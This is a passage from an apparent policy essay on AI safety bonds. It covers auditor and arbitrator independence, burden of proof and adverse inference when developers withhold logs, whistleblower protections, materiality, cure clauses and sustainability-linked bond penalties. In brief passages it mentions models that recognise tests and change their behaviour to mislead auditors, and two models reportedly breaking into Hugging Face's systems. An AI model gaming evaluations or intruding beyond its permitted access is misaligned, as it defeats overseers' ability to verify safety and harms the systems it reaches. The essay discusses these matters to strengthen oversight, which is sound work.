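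Evaluators also depend on developers for access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually share non-public information under individually negotiated contracts, and can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. A nonprofit that takes no money from a developer may still need early access to its models to publish research and attract donors. In that case, V should include the value of that access as well as any fees.

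Boeing is an extreme case of dependence because its own employees help certify its aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected employees of aircraft makers approve designs on its behalf, and in 2009 it began letting Boeing choose and manage these employees itself. Boeing surveyed them in 2016, while the 737 MAX was being certified. According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, 39 per cent of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two 737 MAX aircraft later crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

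Delegation was only one of the causes the committee identified. Boeing had also kept the FAA from understanding how powerful a new flight-control system was, and independent certifiers might have been misled too. Delegation also has an advantage, since Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the employees a manufacturer selects for this work and prohibited manufacturers from interfering with it. An AI developer's own safety staff could likewise supply valuable evidence about a breach, but their sign-off shouldn't be enough to prevent forfeiture.

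### Who pays AI evaluators now?

AI evaluators are currently funded in different ways. METR says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Companies such as Irregular, which tested GPT-5.3-Codex, sell their services to developers. Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute, but it generally relies on developers to grant access voluntarily. Under the White House accord, each of the six companies hires its own external auditor.

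Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard terms stop companies from shopping for auditors, and that people wait before moving between developers and auditors. They also want a nonprofit body that could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, and so could gain or lose business from such rules.

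The AI risk bond proposal goes further by having a neutral third party assign auditors in rotation from an approved pool. Auditors could not sell advice to the developers they audit or receive fees that depend on their findings. An oversight board would review a random selection of reports and penalise biased or incompetent work.

Disclosure is the cheapest of these measures and probably the weakest. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of jars of coins using advice from others who earned more when the estimates were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this exaggerated more, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. A public trust may well be more sceptical than the students in that experiment, but it still wouldn't know how much to adjust an auditor's findings just because it knew the auditor had a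 conflict.

Studies of credit analysts give only mixed support for waiting periods. In a field with so few specialists, a two-year ban on joining any developer could discourage the best people from becoming auditors. A ban on joining only the developer they had judged would deal with the main danger and discourage fewer people.

The ban on selling advice has a precedent in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, quoted in Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*. The Act stops accounting firms from selling many other services to companies they audit. The ban makes sense for AI because a laboratory that helped design a model's safeguards would be judging its own work. But the ban does not address the audit fee itself.

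The Gujarat evidence supports combining assignment by a neutral party, payment from a central pool and back-checks. Gujarat's older safeguards hadn't kept auditors honest while the plants chose and paid them. Rules for AI auditors could fail in the same way if they let developers choose and pay the auditors. The accuracy bonus may also be compatible with a ban on result-based fees, since it rewards an auditor for matching a second test, whether or not either test finds a breach.

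The small number of AI developers is a problem, though. With hundreds of plants, checking a fifth of the readings shows how accurate each auditor is. With six developers that each release three major models a year, a fifth would be about four models spread across all the auditors, too few to judge each one. A $1 billion bond can easily pay for a second laboratory to repeat every test instead, at perhaps a few million dollars each time. Random assignment also offers less protection if only four laboratories are qualified, because each will expect to be assigned the same developer again and may want other work from it in the meantime.

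A developer could pay the whole cost of testing into a fund at signing and have no control over the fund afterward. The fund would pay each laboratory the same fee regardless of its results. The developer would still bear the cost, but it couldn't use the fund to reward or punish anyone.

### Arbitrators who hope for another appointment

Arbitrators have no permanent salary and depend on future appointments, which could bias them towards the parties that appoint them. In an ordinary commercial case, this bias is limited because beneficiaries won't appoint an arbitrator who always favours developers, and neither side can choose the presiding arbitrator alone.

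Appointments can still bias the decision. In a 2017 experiment, Sergio Puig and Anton Strezhnev gave arbitration specialists a hypothetical dispute. When deciding who should pay the costs, the specialists favoured the side that had supposedly appointed them. This is a reason to let an institution choose all three arbitrators, or at least not to tell the arbitrators who appointed them.

The danger of bias is greater if only one side appears regularly. The Harvard law professor Elizabeth Bartholet used to arbitrate consumer debt cases for a private company, the National Arbitration Forum. She said that after she ruled against a credit card company, the forum removed her from 11 other cases involving the same company. Choosing from a random list of candidates doesn't fully solve the problem. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied disputes between American brokerage firms and their customers,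 in which both sides strike names from a randomly generated list. The firms knew more about the arbitrators' records and used that knowledge to get panels that favoured the industry. This gave arbitrators who wanted to be selected a reason to favour the industry.

If one public trust were the beneficiary of six developers' bonds, it would appear in every dispute, while each developer might appear only once. Arbitrators could then lean towards forfeiture. Both sides should get each candidate arbitrator's full record, including earlier appointments by anyone connected with the trust or the industry.

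Members of a standing board have a steadier income but may depend more on a single bond. If a member earns $400,000 a year and both sides must agree to a renewal, either side can end that income when the term expires. A single non-renewable term lasting as long as the bond would remove this threat. The developer and the trust could each pay half the fees in advance, and neither should be able to dismiss a member without the other's consent or an order from the appointing institution.

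## How can a breach be proved when the developer holds the evidence?

A panel with no stake in the outcome can still decide wrongly, because it can judge only the evidence it is given. The developer has the test logs, the records of who used a model and the model itself. The beneficiary may have little more than a system card, press reports and a tip from an employee.

Whether that is enough depends partly on the burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and the standard of proof, which is how sure the adjudicator must be. In most civil cases the claimant bears the burden and must show that its claim is more likely true than not. Some claims need "clear and convincing" evidence, which lawyers sometimes put at about 75 per cent certainty, and criminal convictions need proof beyond reasonable doubt, perhaps 95 per cent. Judges mostly avoid such numbers. A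 bond's terms can set any standard and put the burden on either side.

### Errors in both directions

Suppose beneficiaries bring 1,000 claims, and the developer broke its promise in 100 of them. Before seeing any evidence, a panel should put the chance of breach in any one claim at 10 per cent. The evidence in each claim is either strong, middling or weak.

| Evidence | Developers in breach | Compliant developers | Chance of breach |
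|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40 | 9 | 82% |
| Middling | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| Weak | 28 | 855 | 3% |

Middling evidence turns up in 32 per cent of cases with a breach and 4 per cent of cases without one, so it is eight times as likely after a breach. But compliant developers outnumber the rest by nine to one, so the evidence raises the odds of a breach from 1:9 to 8:9. That is a probability of about 47 per cent, which is not enough to show that a breach is more likely than not. If beneficiaries chose their claims more carefully and 30 per cent were sound, the same evidence would raise the probability to 77 per cent.

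| Rule | Breaches missed, out of 100 | False forfeitures, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary must show that breach is 95% likely | 100 | 0 |
| Beneficiary must show that breach is more likely than not | 60 | 9 |
| Developer must show that compliance is at least 75% likely | 28 | 45 |

With each rule down the table, the panel misses fewer breaches but punishes more innocent developers. The last rule deters best here because the gap between the forfeiture rates for guilty and innocent developers is 67 percentage points, compared with 39 under the ordinary civil standard. But 45 of its 117 forfeitures would be mistakes, and a compliant developer facing a claim on a $1 billion bond would expect to lose $50 million instead of $10 million.

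Moving the burden of proof without raising the standard would change nothing in this example, because a developer with middling evidence against it is still 53 per cent likely to have complied. But real panels don't calculate like this, and they often end up unsure, in which case the side with the burden loses. That side also loses if it offers no evidence, which matters a good deal when one side has all the logs.

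### When the logs don't arrive

Suppose the panel orders all 1,000 developers to hand over their test logs, and 95 per cent of the 900 compliant developers do so, but only 30 per cent of the 100 in breach. Then 45 compliant developers and 70 in breach fail to produce the logs. A developer in breach is therefore 14 times as likely to fail as a compliant one, and the failure alone raises the chance of breach from 10 to 61 per cent. That meets the ordinary civil standard of proof without anyone having read the logs. Combined with middling evidence, the failure would raise the chance to about 93 per cent, if the two are independent.

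When a party withholds evidence, a court may infer that the evidence would have hurt that party's case. Lawyers call this an adverse inference. In the English case of *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and kept them. The goldsmith didn't produce the stones in court, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality. Many arbitrators follow the International Bar Association's evidence rules, which let them draw similar conclusions about a document that a party withholds without a satisfactory explanation.

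The 61 per cent depends on how often honest developers fail to produce their logs. If they failed 20 per cent of the time instead of 5, the chance of breach would be 28 per cent. If they failed 1 per cent of the time, it would be 89 per cent. Better record-keeping by honest developers therefore makes a missing log stronger evidence of a breach.

Developers would also adapt to the rule. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that if buyers assume the worst about whatever a seller withholds, sellers with good news will disclose it, and silence becomes a reliable sign of bad news. This holds only if sellers can't forge what they disclose. If developers in breach learned to falsify their logs and produced them 80 per cent of the time, a failure to produce logs would raise the chance of breach to only 31 per cent.

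A bond's terms can go further than allowing an inference and require the panel to presume a breach unless the developer disproves it. The European Commission proposed such presumptions in its AI Liability Directive of 2022, for people suing over harm caused by AI. A claimant who had a plausible case about a high-risk system, and had made proportionate attempts to get the evidence directly, could ask a court to order disclosure. If the company disobeyed, the court would presume that it had breached the relevant duty of care, unless the company rebutted this. Under further conditions, the court would also presume that the company's fault had caused what the system did.

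The directive never became law because the EU abandoned it in early 2025 (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). Part of the idea survives in the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which lets courts presume a defect if the maker withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose. That directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A safety bond with a conduct trigger would need only the presumption about fault, since the bond's beneficiary doesn't have to prove that anyone suffered harm.

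Reversing the burden of proof is fair for facts that a careful developer can easily record, such as whether it had monitoring switched on, but much less fair for facts that nobody can measure well. OpenAI had no robust test of whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, so requiring it to prove the absence of autonomy would have penalized the company for a gap in the science.

The bond can also treat refusal of access as a breach in itself, so the adjudicator doesn't have to infer what the withheld evidence would show. Under the World Anti-Doping Code, an athlete who refuses to give a sample commits a violation and faces a ban of up to four years, the same as for deliberate doping. If the penalty for refusal were lighter, guilty athletes would refuse. A developer would likewise withhold its logs if doing so cost $50 million and producing them cost $1 billion. Missed tests, however, count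 as a violation only after three failures in twelve months.

### Good reasons for not handing over evidence

Test logs can reveal how a developer trains its models, and the laboratory that reads them may soon work for a rival. Companies planning a merger handle the same problem by having a separate "clean team" read the secret material and keeping that team out of commercial decisions. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, with auditors working on the developer's premises or on devices the developer monitors. They also describe a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used secure hardware to protect both the model and the tests, though only on small systems that weren't in production.

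Security is a harder objection, because a person who can copy a model's weights can leak them. An inspection could therefore cause the theft that the developer promised to prevent. Running the tests on the developer's machines avoids this, but gives the developer more opportunity to interfere. Export controls may also bar foreign nationals from seeing some material, which could exclude part of an international panel.

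Developers can also lose evidence innocently, as when systems overwrite old logs or engineers abandon experiments without labelling them. In American federal courts, if a party loses electronic records that it should have kept, a judge can tell the jury to presume the records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive the other side of them. That intent is difficult to prove against a developer that simply set its logs to delete after 30 days.

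Requiring a developer to keep every record can also compromise users' privacy. In May 2025 a judge in the copyright case brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises to users. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September. A bond could mostly avoid this problem by requiring the developer to keep records of tests and internal use, but not customers' conversations.

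### What outsiders can establish now

The most systematic attempt to check developers' promises from outside is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It covers eight commitments that companies made in 2023 and 2024. The researchers divided these into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for 16 companies, giving 480 scores. They used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and journalism. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 75.6 per cent, and the whole group settled the rest.

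The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83.3 per cent and Apple last with 13.3 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights. (The average on that commitment is 17 per cent in the abstract but 22.9 per cent in the results. Only the lower figure fits the scores given for individual companies.)

A company scored zero if the search found no adequate evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company could therefore have kept a promise and still scored zero, since most of the commitments didn't require it to publish proof. Other scores were too high. Companies that make no audio or images got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, which helped raise the average for that commitment to 92.2 per cent.

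This is a reasonable way to encourage disclosure, but a poor basis for taking someone's money. Only Anthropic had documented a programme for detecting insider threats. Suppose that 10 per cent of companies have no such programme, and that 90 per cent of those with one don't disclose it publicly. A company's silence would then raise the chance that it had none only from 10 to 11 per cent. Silence becomes suspicious when a panel has ordered disclosure, because companies are normally silent only towards the public. The study itself advises that a commitment should specify what evidence would show that a company had met it.

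California's SB 53 has since given outsiders some more material by requiring large developers to summarise their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators when they release a model. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. That is long enough for a panel ruling on a three-year bond to demand it.

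Much of the rest goes only to the state. Developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Both are exempt from the state's public records law. The confidentiality of the internal-use summaries was a late change to the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A bond could require the developer to send the panel a copy of everything it files with the state.

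### What each level of access could reveal

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that indicate how far a reader can rely on an audit. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Access | Cost | Could reveal | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries to one system for some weeks, and a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | A dangerous capability that standard tests can find | Records that don't match what the developer did |
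| 2 | Months of work with samples of logs, computing records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | A skipped release check or cherry-picked test results | An undisclosed model or training run |
| 3 | Full access for years, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | A large secret training run, and most concealment | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous checks of hardware, and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Even small hidden runs by a determined cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

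By January 2026, auditors had tried Level 1, and Brundage and colleagues expected Level 2 to be possible by mid-2026. They thought Level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and Level 4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment in both soon.

Level 2 would probably have been enough to find out which safeguards OpenAI had in place while its staff were using GPT-5.3-Codex. A promise to halt training is much harder to check. OpenAI itself announced that it had gone on training Astra in August. Had it kept quiet, an auditor would have needed something like Level 3 to detect the training. At $4 million a year, auditing at that level would cost $12 million over a three-year bond, or 1.2 per cent of the $1 billion at stake.

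Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without good reason, and they cite two financial auditing standards. Under those standards, however, an accountant who can't get enough evidence only qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, and doesn't conclude that the accounts are false. The precedent therefore fits a bond whose return depends on a certificate of compliance better than one whose forfeiture depends on a finding of breach.

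*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes another limit of access. Forced disclosure works when the only obstacle is a trade secret, but a model that recognises tests and changes its behaviour can mislead even an auditor who has its weights and every training log. Logs can prove whether the developer ran a promised test, but they may not be enough to prove that the model was safe.

### Employees who know

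An employee can tell a panel which logs to ask for. Suppose 20 people know about a breach and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 64 per cent, but this falls to 18 per cent if fear cuts each person's chance to 1 per cent. With the earlier values for the panel and the courts and no waiver, the expected loss from breaking a promise backed by $1 billion would then fall from about $404 million to $115 million.

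SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* (2025) says they can safely report to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities and internal compliance officers. According to the legislative digest that CalMatters publishes, large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these employees to use if they believe in good faith that they have information indicating such a violation or danger. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) says the employee who reports gets monthly updates, while officers and directors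 get quarterly summaries.

The protection is fairly narrow because it covers only "covered employees". *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) describes these as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across a falsified test might not qualify. The legislature removed contractors late in the process, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) is also critical, but calls the secure reporting channel and the duty to post notices of employees' rights a step forward. For a bond, the list of recipients may matter most, because it includes neither a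 beneficiary nor a panel.

It doesn't include an outside evaluator either, and contact with one became an issue at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate after two of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

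OpenAI said its investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings concerned safety or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also alleged a pattern of misconduct, but the company gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

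Korbak gives a different account. He says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, says that the company was developing its policies "in real time" during the investigation and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning easy to monitor. He says that senior people knew and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang says that OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking to the press.

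An outsider can't tell who is right. OpenAI has published neither the rules it relied on nor what the three researchers did. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company's habits may differ from its written rules. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, makes the wider point that, for now, AI laboratories alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. None of this is evidence that OpenAI broke a safety promise. But the next time an evaluator asks an employee for a log, the employee may hesitate, and the researchers say that former colleagues are already afraid to speak. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep Sam Altman's September promise of ongoing, employee-like access for evaluators.

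### Clauses for the bond

The developer and the beneficiary can settle most of these questions before a dispute, when neither knows which side the answers will favour. They might agree on the following terms.

> The Developer keeps a copy of every Covered Model that its staff use, the settings, logs and results of every safety test (including abandoned tests), and its records of computing use and release decisions. It keeps them until one year after this bond ends or until any dispute about the bond is over, whichever is later. Every Friday it sends the Holder a digital fingerprint of that week's records. Within five business days of a written request, it lets the Panel's reviewer examine any of these records on its premises. The reviewer removes nothing, answers only the Panel's questions, and decides which details to withhold from the Beneficiary. Refusing an inspection for ten days after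 a written warning is a breach of this bond. If the Developer does not produce a record, the Panel presumes that the record supports the claim, unless the Developer reported the loss within ten days of discovering it and shows that it was accidental. Any employee or contractor may speak in confidence to the Panel's lawyer, and may answer questions from an evaluator that the Panel has named. If the Developer dismisses or disciplines that person within two years, it must prove that it would have done so anyway.

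A digital fingerprint is a short code computed from a file that changes if anybody alters the file. The holder could store the fingerprints without seeing any secrets, and the panel could later use them to check that the logs it receives are the ones that existed that Friday. An employee might expose a log that was false from the start or a test that the developer never recorded, but the fingerprints wouldn't.

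The inspection clause lets the reviewer, rather than the developer, decide what is too sensitive to share. The beneficiary then has to argue about evidence it can't read, which is unfair. A security-cleared lawyer who sees everything and argues for the beneficiary would help, but couldn't ask it about the details.

The burden of proof in the last clause resembles the one in California's general whistleblower law. Under that law, an employee who shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal wins unless the employer proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. Under such a clause, OpenAI could still have dismissed someone for reading an executive's email, but it would have had to show the panel its reasons. The clause protects only contact with the panel and its evaluators, so a developer could still punish a leak to a newspaper or a rival. The clause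 should also give the employee a direct right to compensation, because a ruling against the developer wouldn't replace a lost salary.

Keeping a copy of each model is the riskiest of these duties, because it means storing for years a model that may be dangerous and that somebody may want to steal. But it lets the panel retest the model two years later with better methods, which could be the only way to settle whether the model had been hiding what it could do.

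## How serious must a breach be, and how much should be forfeited?

A developer that loses a week of test logs and a developer that releases a dangerous model could both breach the same bond. If the only possible penalty is forfeiting the whole $1 billion, both lose the same amount. A panel would then be reluctant to rule against a developer for a small breach, and a developer that has already committed one would have little reason to avoid a larger one.

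### When every breach costs a billion dollars

Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, argued that if a court convicts only when it has no reasonable doubt, a heavier penalty makes conviction less likely. Imposing the maximum penalty for every offence may therefore encourage crime. Economists had previously treated the size of a fine and the chance of conviction as separate choices, which suggested that a government could save on policing by catching few offenders and fining them as much as possible.

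A simple example shows how this could happen to a bond. Suppose a panel thinks that missing a breach does $100 million of harm, and that wrongly taking a sum B from an innocent developer does B of harm. If it puts the chance of breach at P, it will order forfeiture only if

P × $100 million ≥ (1 − P) × B

Suppose also that when a breach has occurred, the evidence leaves the panel 95 per cent sure of it in 20 per cent of cases, 80 per cent sure in 50 per cent, and 60 per cent sure in the remaining 30 per cent.

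| Forfeit | How sure the panel must be | Breaches it finds | Average loss per breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | 60% | 100% | $150 million |
| $400 million | 80% | 70% | $280 million |
| $1 billion | 91% | 20% | $200 million |

The billion-dollar forfeit deters less than the $400 million one. In law, the standard of proof usually doesn't depend on the sum at stake, but juries seem to have demanded stronger proof when the punishment was harsher, much as the model assumes arbitrators would for larger forfeits. Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018) studied trials at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, between 1772 and 1871. During that time Parliament abolished the death penalty for one offence after another, and the American Revolution temporarily stopped Britain from transporting convicts overseas. After each kind of change, juries became more likely to convict. This supports the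 direction of the effect but not the numbers in the table, because arbitrators deciding about a company's money may react much less strongly than jurors deciding whether to hang someone.

When stealing 40 shillings' worth of goods from a house was a capital crime, Old Bailey juries sometimes valued the goods at 39 shillings so that they could convict the thief without a death sentence. A panel with only one possible forfeit can't compromise this way, and may decide instead that a late report wasn't a breach at all.

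The other problem concerns marginal deterrence, economists' term for the extra deterrence that a heavier penalty provides against a worse offence. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974, first published in 1970) gives the example of a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 and so might as well take $5,000. Suppose a developer publicly misses a deadline in March and expects to lose its whole bond. In April it can gain $300 million by releasing an untested model, and it has no more bond to lose by doing so.

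The incentive is weak even if nobody has noticed the first breach. With p at 0.378, the earlier figure for a bond that the beneficiary always enforces, the developer already expects to lose $378 million. If the untested release raises the chance of losing the bond to 0.5, the expected loss grows by only $122 million, much less than the $300 million gain.

### What makes a breach material

Contracts often deal with small breaches through a materiality threshold, the seriousness a breach must reach before it has consequences. Section 241 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, lists five things for a court to consider:

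- how much of the expected benefit the injured party loses
- how well money can compensate for that loss
- how much the party in breach would forfeit
- how likely that party is to put things right
- whether it acted in good faith.

An untested release looks like a material breach on most of these factors. The beneficiary wanted safety and can't easily buy it back with the forfeited money. Delivering a report a week late, with an apology, would probably not be a material breach.

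The third factor is awkward for a bond. It mainly protects people such as a builder who could lose payment for a nearly finished house. But a developer's lawyer would argue that losing $1 billion is also a forfeiture, so the larger the bond, the harder it would be to show that a breach was material. That would make the panel's reluctance part of the legal test.

Company takeovers show how hard it can be to meet a "material" standard. In 2017 Fresenius, a German healthcare group, agreed to buy the American drug maker Akorn for about $4.3 billion. Fresenius pulled out a year later, and in *Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018) the Delaware Court of Chancery held that it could. According to the law firm Fried Frank, this was the first time the court had found, after a trial, that a buyer could end a merger because of a "material adverse effect" on the target.

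Fresenius had shown two kinds of damage. Akorn's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation had fallen by 86 per cent, with no sign of recovery. Akorn had also submitted false data to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and fixing its compliance would take years and cost about 21 per cent of the company's value. The court asked how much a long-term buyer would lose over a period of years. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the result, and either kind of damage would have been enough.

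Buyers have rarely matched this. Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger (2026), in *Are Hints Disclosures?*, quote a Delaware judge who compared such an effect to a Delaware tornado, "frequently alleged but rarely shown to exist". They call a recent finding of one in the Paragon Metals case noteworthy for that reason. Two of a car parts maker's largest customers planned to buy much less, and the trial court thought the company was reasonably likely to default on its loans and face bankruptcy. But the buyer had already completed the purchase and was suing the chief executive for fraud, so the case did not concern a right to walk away from the deal.

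*Channel Medsystems v. Boston Scientific* (2019) is closer to a safety dispute. An executive at Channel, which was developing a single medical device, had falsified test records that went to the FDA. Six of well over a hundred reports contained false data. As Fried Frank explains, the court applied two tests of materiality. Channel had promised that it was in "material compliance" with healthcare law, and the court found, as a "close call", that this was untrue because a reasonable buyer would have wanted to know about the falsified records. But Boston Scientific could end the $275 million deal only if the falsehood was likely to cause a material adverse effect. The FDA had accepted Channel's plan to fix the problem and approved the device before trial, so Boston Scientific had to complete the purchase.

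The court said that "a mere risk" of such an effect wasn't enough. Applied to a safety bond, that standard would excuse almost every breach that hadn't yet hurt anyone. A developer could release a model without testing it, pass the test two months later and argue, as Channel did, that the problem hadn't mattered. A bond that uses the word "material" should require the panel to judge the danger as it stood on the day of the breach, whatever happened afterwards.

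Clauses would often be better without the word "material". The redrafted xAI clause applies if the developer "gives anyone except the Laboratory access" to a model too early. Changing this to "material access" would protect a developer that accidentally gave one customer access for ten minutes, but the parties could then argue about whether access by 200 customers for two days was material. The clause could instead exempt access by up to 50 people for up to 24 hours. A developer might deliberately exploit that exemption, but the damage it could do would be limited, and a panel could use the access records to decide whether the exemption applied.

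### Time to put it right

The notice that starts a cure period should identify the breach and what the developer must do about it. Ten business days might be enough to deliver a missing report or switch monitoring back on, while replacing an unsuitable auditor could take two months. The terms should specify who decides whether the breach has been cured, since a developer may deliver a report with half the results missing.

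A bond agreement should limit how many times a developer can avoid default by fixing a breach after a warning. Otherwise, a developer could deliver every safety report late, just before the time to fix the breach runs out, and never be in default. Some corporate loans have a similar limit. They let a borrower's owners fix a broken financial condition by putting in more cash, but commonly no more than twice in any four quarters and only a few times during the loan.

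Stigler gives a reason to treat the first lapse lightly. Someone may commit a first offence almost by accident, and each further one gives the authorities more evidence of how that person normally behaves. If a careful developer misses 5 per cent of its deadlines and a careless one misses 40 per cent, one missed deadline is eight times as likely from the careless developer, and two in a row are 64 times as likely if the misses are independent. Economic theory is less clear about whether to raise the penalty for repeat offences. Polinsky and Rubinfeld (1991), in *A Model of Optimal Fines for Repeat Offenders*, found that it may be best to punish a second offence more than the first, less, or equally, depending on what offenders stand to gain.

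Some breaches have no real cure. If someone steals a model's weights, better security won't get the copies back. Withdrawing an unsafe model stops further use through the developer's service, but it can't undo the help the model already gave a user who wanted to make a weapon.

A loosely worded cure clause might cover these breaches anyway. In *Schuler v Wickman* (1974), a British sales agent had promised to visit six car manufacturers every week but missed some visits. The contract allowed 60 days to "remedy" a material breach. Lord Reid, in the House of Lords, thought "remedy" naturally meant putting matters right for the future, since nobody can go back and make a missed visit. On that reading, a developer whose weights had been stolen could cure the breach by repairing the server. The bond should therefore list the breaches that the cure clause doesn't cover.

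A cure right can also let a developer breach its commitments until it is caught and still keep its bond. Suppose a promised monitoring system costs $3 million a month to run, and the developer quietly leaves it off. If the chance of discovery is 10 per cent each month, the developer saves $30 million on average before it is caught. It then switches the system on within ten days of receiving notice and forfeits nothing.

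To prevent this, the developer should pay a charge for every day since the lapse began, even if it fixes the problem promptly after the notice. If the lapse were certain to be discovered eventually, a charge just above $3 million a month would remove the gain. If the chance of discovery were 60 per cent, the charge would have to exceed $5 million a month. The panel would also need to know when the lapse began, which the weekly fingerprints of the developer's records could also help establish. If the records don't show a start date, the panel could count from the last day they show the system running.

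### What Enel paid for missing its target

Companies already accept graduated payments for broken promises when they issue sustainability-linked bonds. These are loans from investors on which the borrower pays more interest if it misses a stated environmental or social target. The increase, called a coupon step-up, is usually 0.25 percentage points a year. The Italian energy company Enel issued the first of these bonds in 2019.

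In one bond issue, described by the business association WBCSD, Enel promised investors that its power plants would emit no more than 148 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour by 2023. The actual figure was about 160. Bloomberg's *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds* put the total extra interest at roughly €83 million, the largest such penalty to date. BNN Bloomberg (2024) estimated the annual cost at around €25 million, or roughly 0.4 per cent of Enel's 2023 ordinary net income of about €6.5 billion.

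The payment was almost automatic. Enel reported the missed target itself and told bondholders that it would pay, although it had a good excuse. According to GlobalCapital's *After its step-up, Enel should issue an SLB*, the Italian and Spanish governments had made power companies burn more coal after Russia invaded Ukraine. GlobalCapital thought that embarrassment would probably have hurt Enel more than the payment, but that the excuse spared it the embarrassment. Enel might have fought harder if a billion euros had been at stake.

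The Greek utility PPC had missed a target a year earlier. Its step-up was 0.5 percentage points on €775 million of debt, or about €4 million a year, according to S&P Global (2023). Euromoney's *An issuer missing its targets means that SLBs work* reports that the rating agency Fitch believed the miss had little effect on PPC's borrowing costs, even though funds with an environmental or social label held 60 per cent of the bonds.

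Some bondholders do better when the borrower misses its target. IPE, a magazine for pension investors, reported that the affected Enel bonds outperformed the company's other bonds by 0.59 per cent on average after the miss. If holders have to enforce the promise, this gives them a reason to do so, but it may also lead them to prefer a breach.

TwentyFour Asset Management's *Small miss for Enel, big step for the sector* says that investors often doubt whether the targets are ambitious and find it hard to imagine the step-up ever happening. Before Enel's miss, IPE counted only two other issuers that had missed a target, though the market was still young. Julian Kölbel and Adrien-Paul Lambillon found in 2022 that many issuers saved more in interest by offering such a bond than they could lose by missing the target. In the same year, Imtiaz Ul Haq and Djeneba Doumbia, at the World Bank, described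 ways issuers can shrink the penalty further. An issuer can set the target date near the end of the bond's life, so the higher rate applies only briefly, or keep the right to repay the bond early.

A step-up of 0.25 percentage points on $1 billion for three years comes to $7.5 million. A developer that could gain $300 million from an early release would gladly pay that. Payment on sustainability-linked bonds is therefore nearly certain, but the amount is too small to stop a developer from breaking a promise it is strongly tempted to break.

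### Small and certain, or large and doubtful

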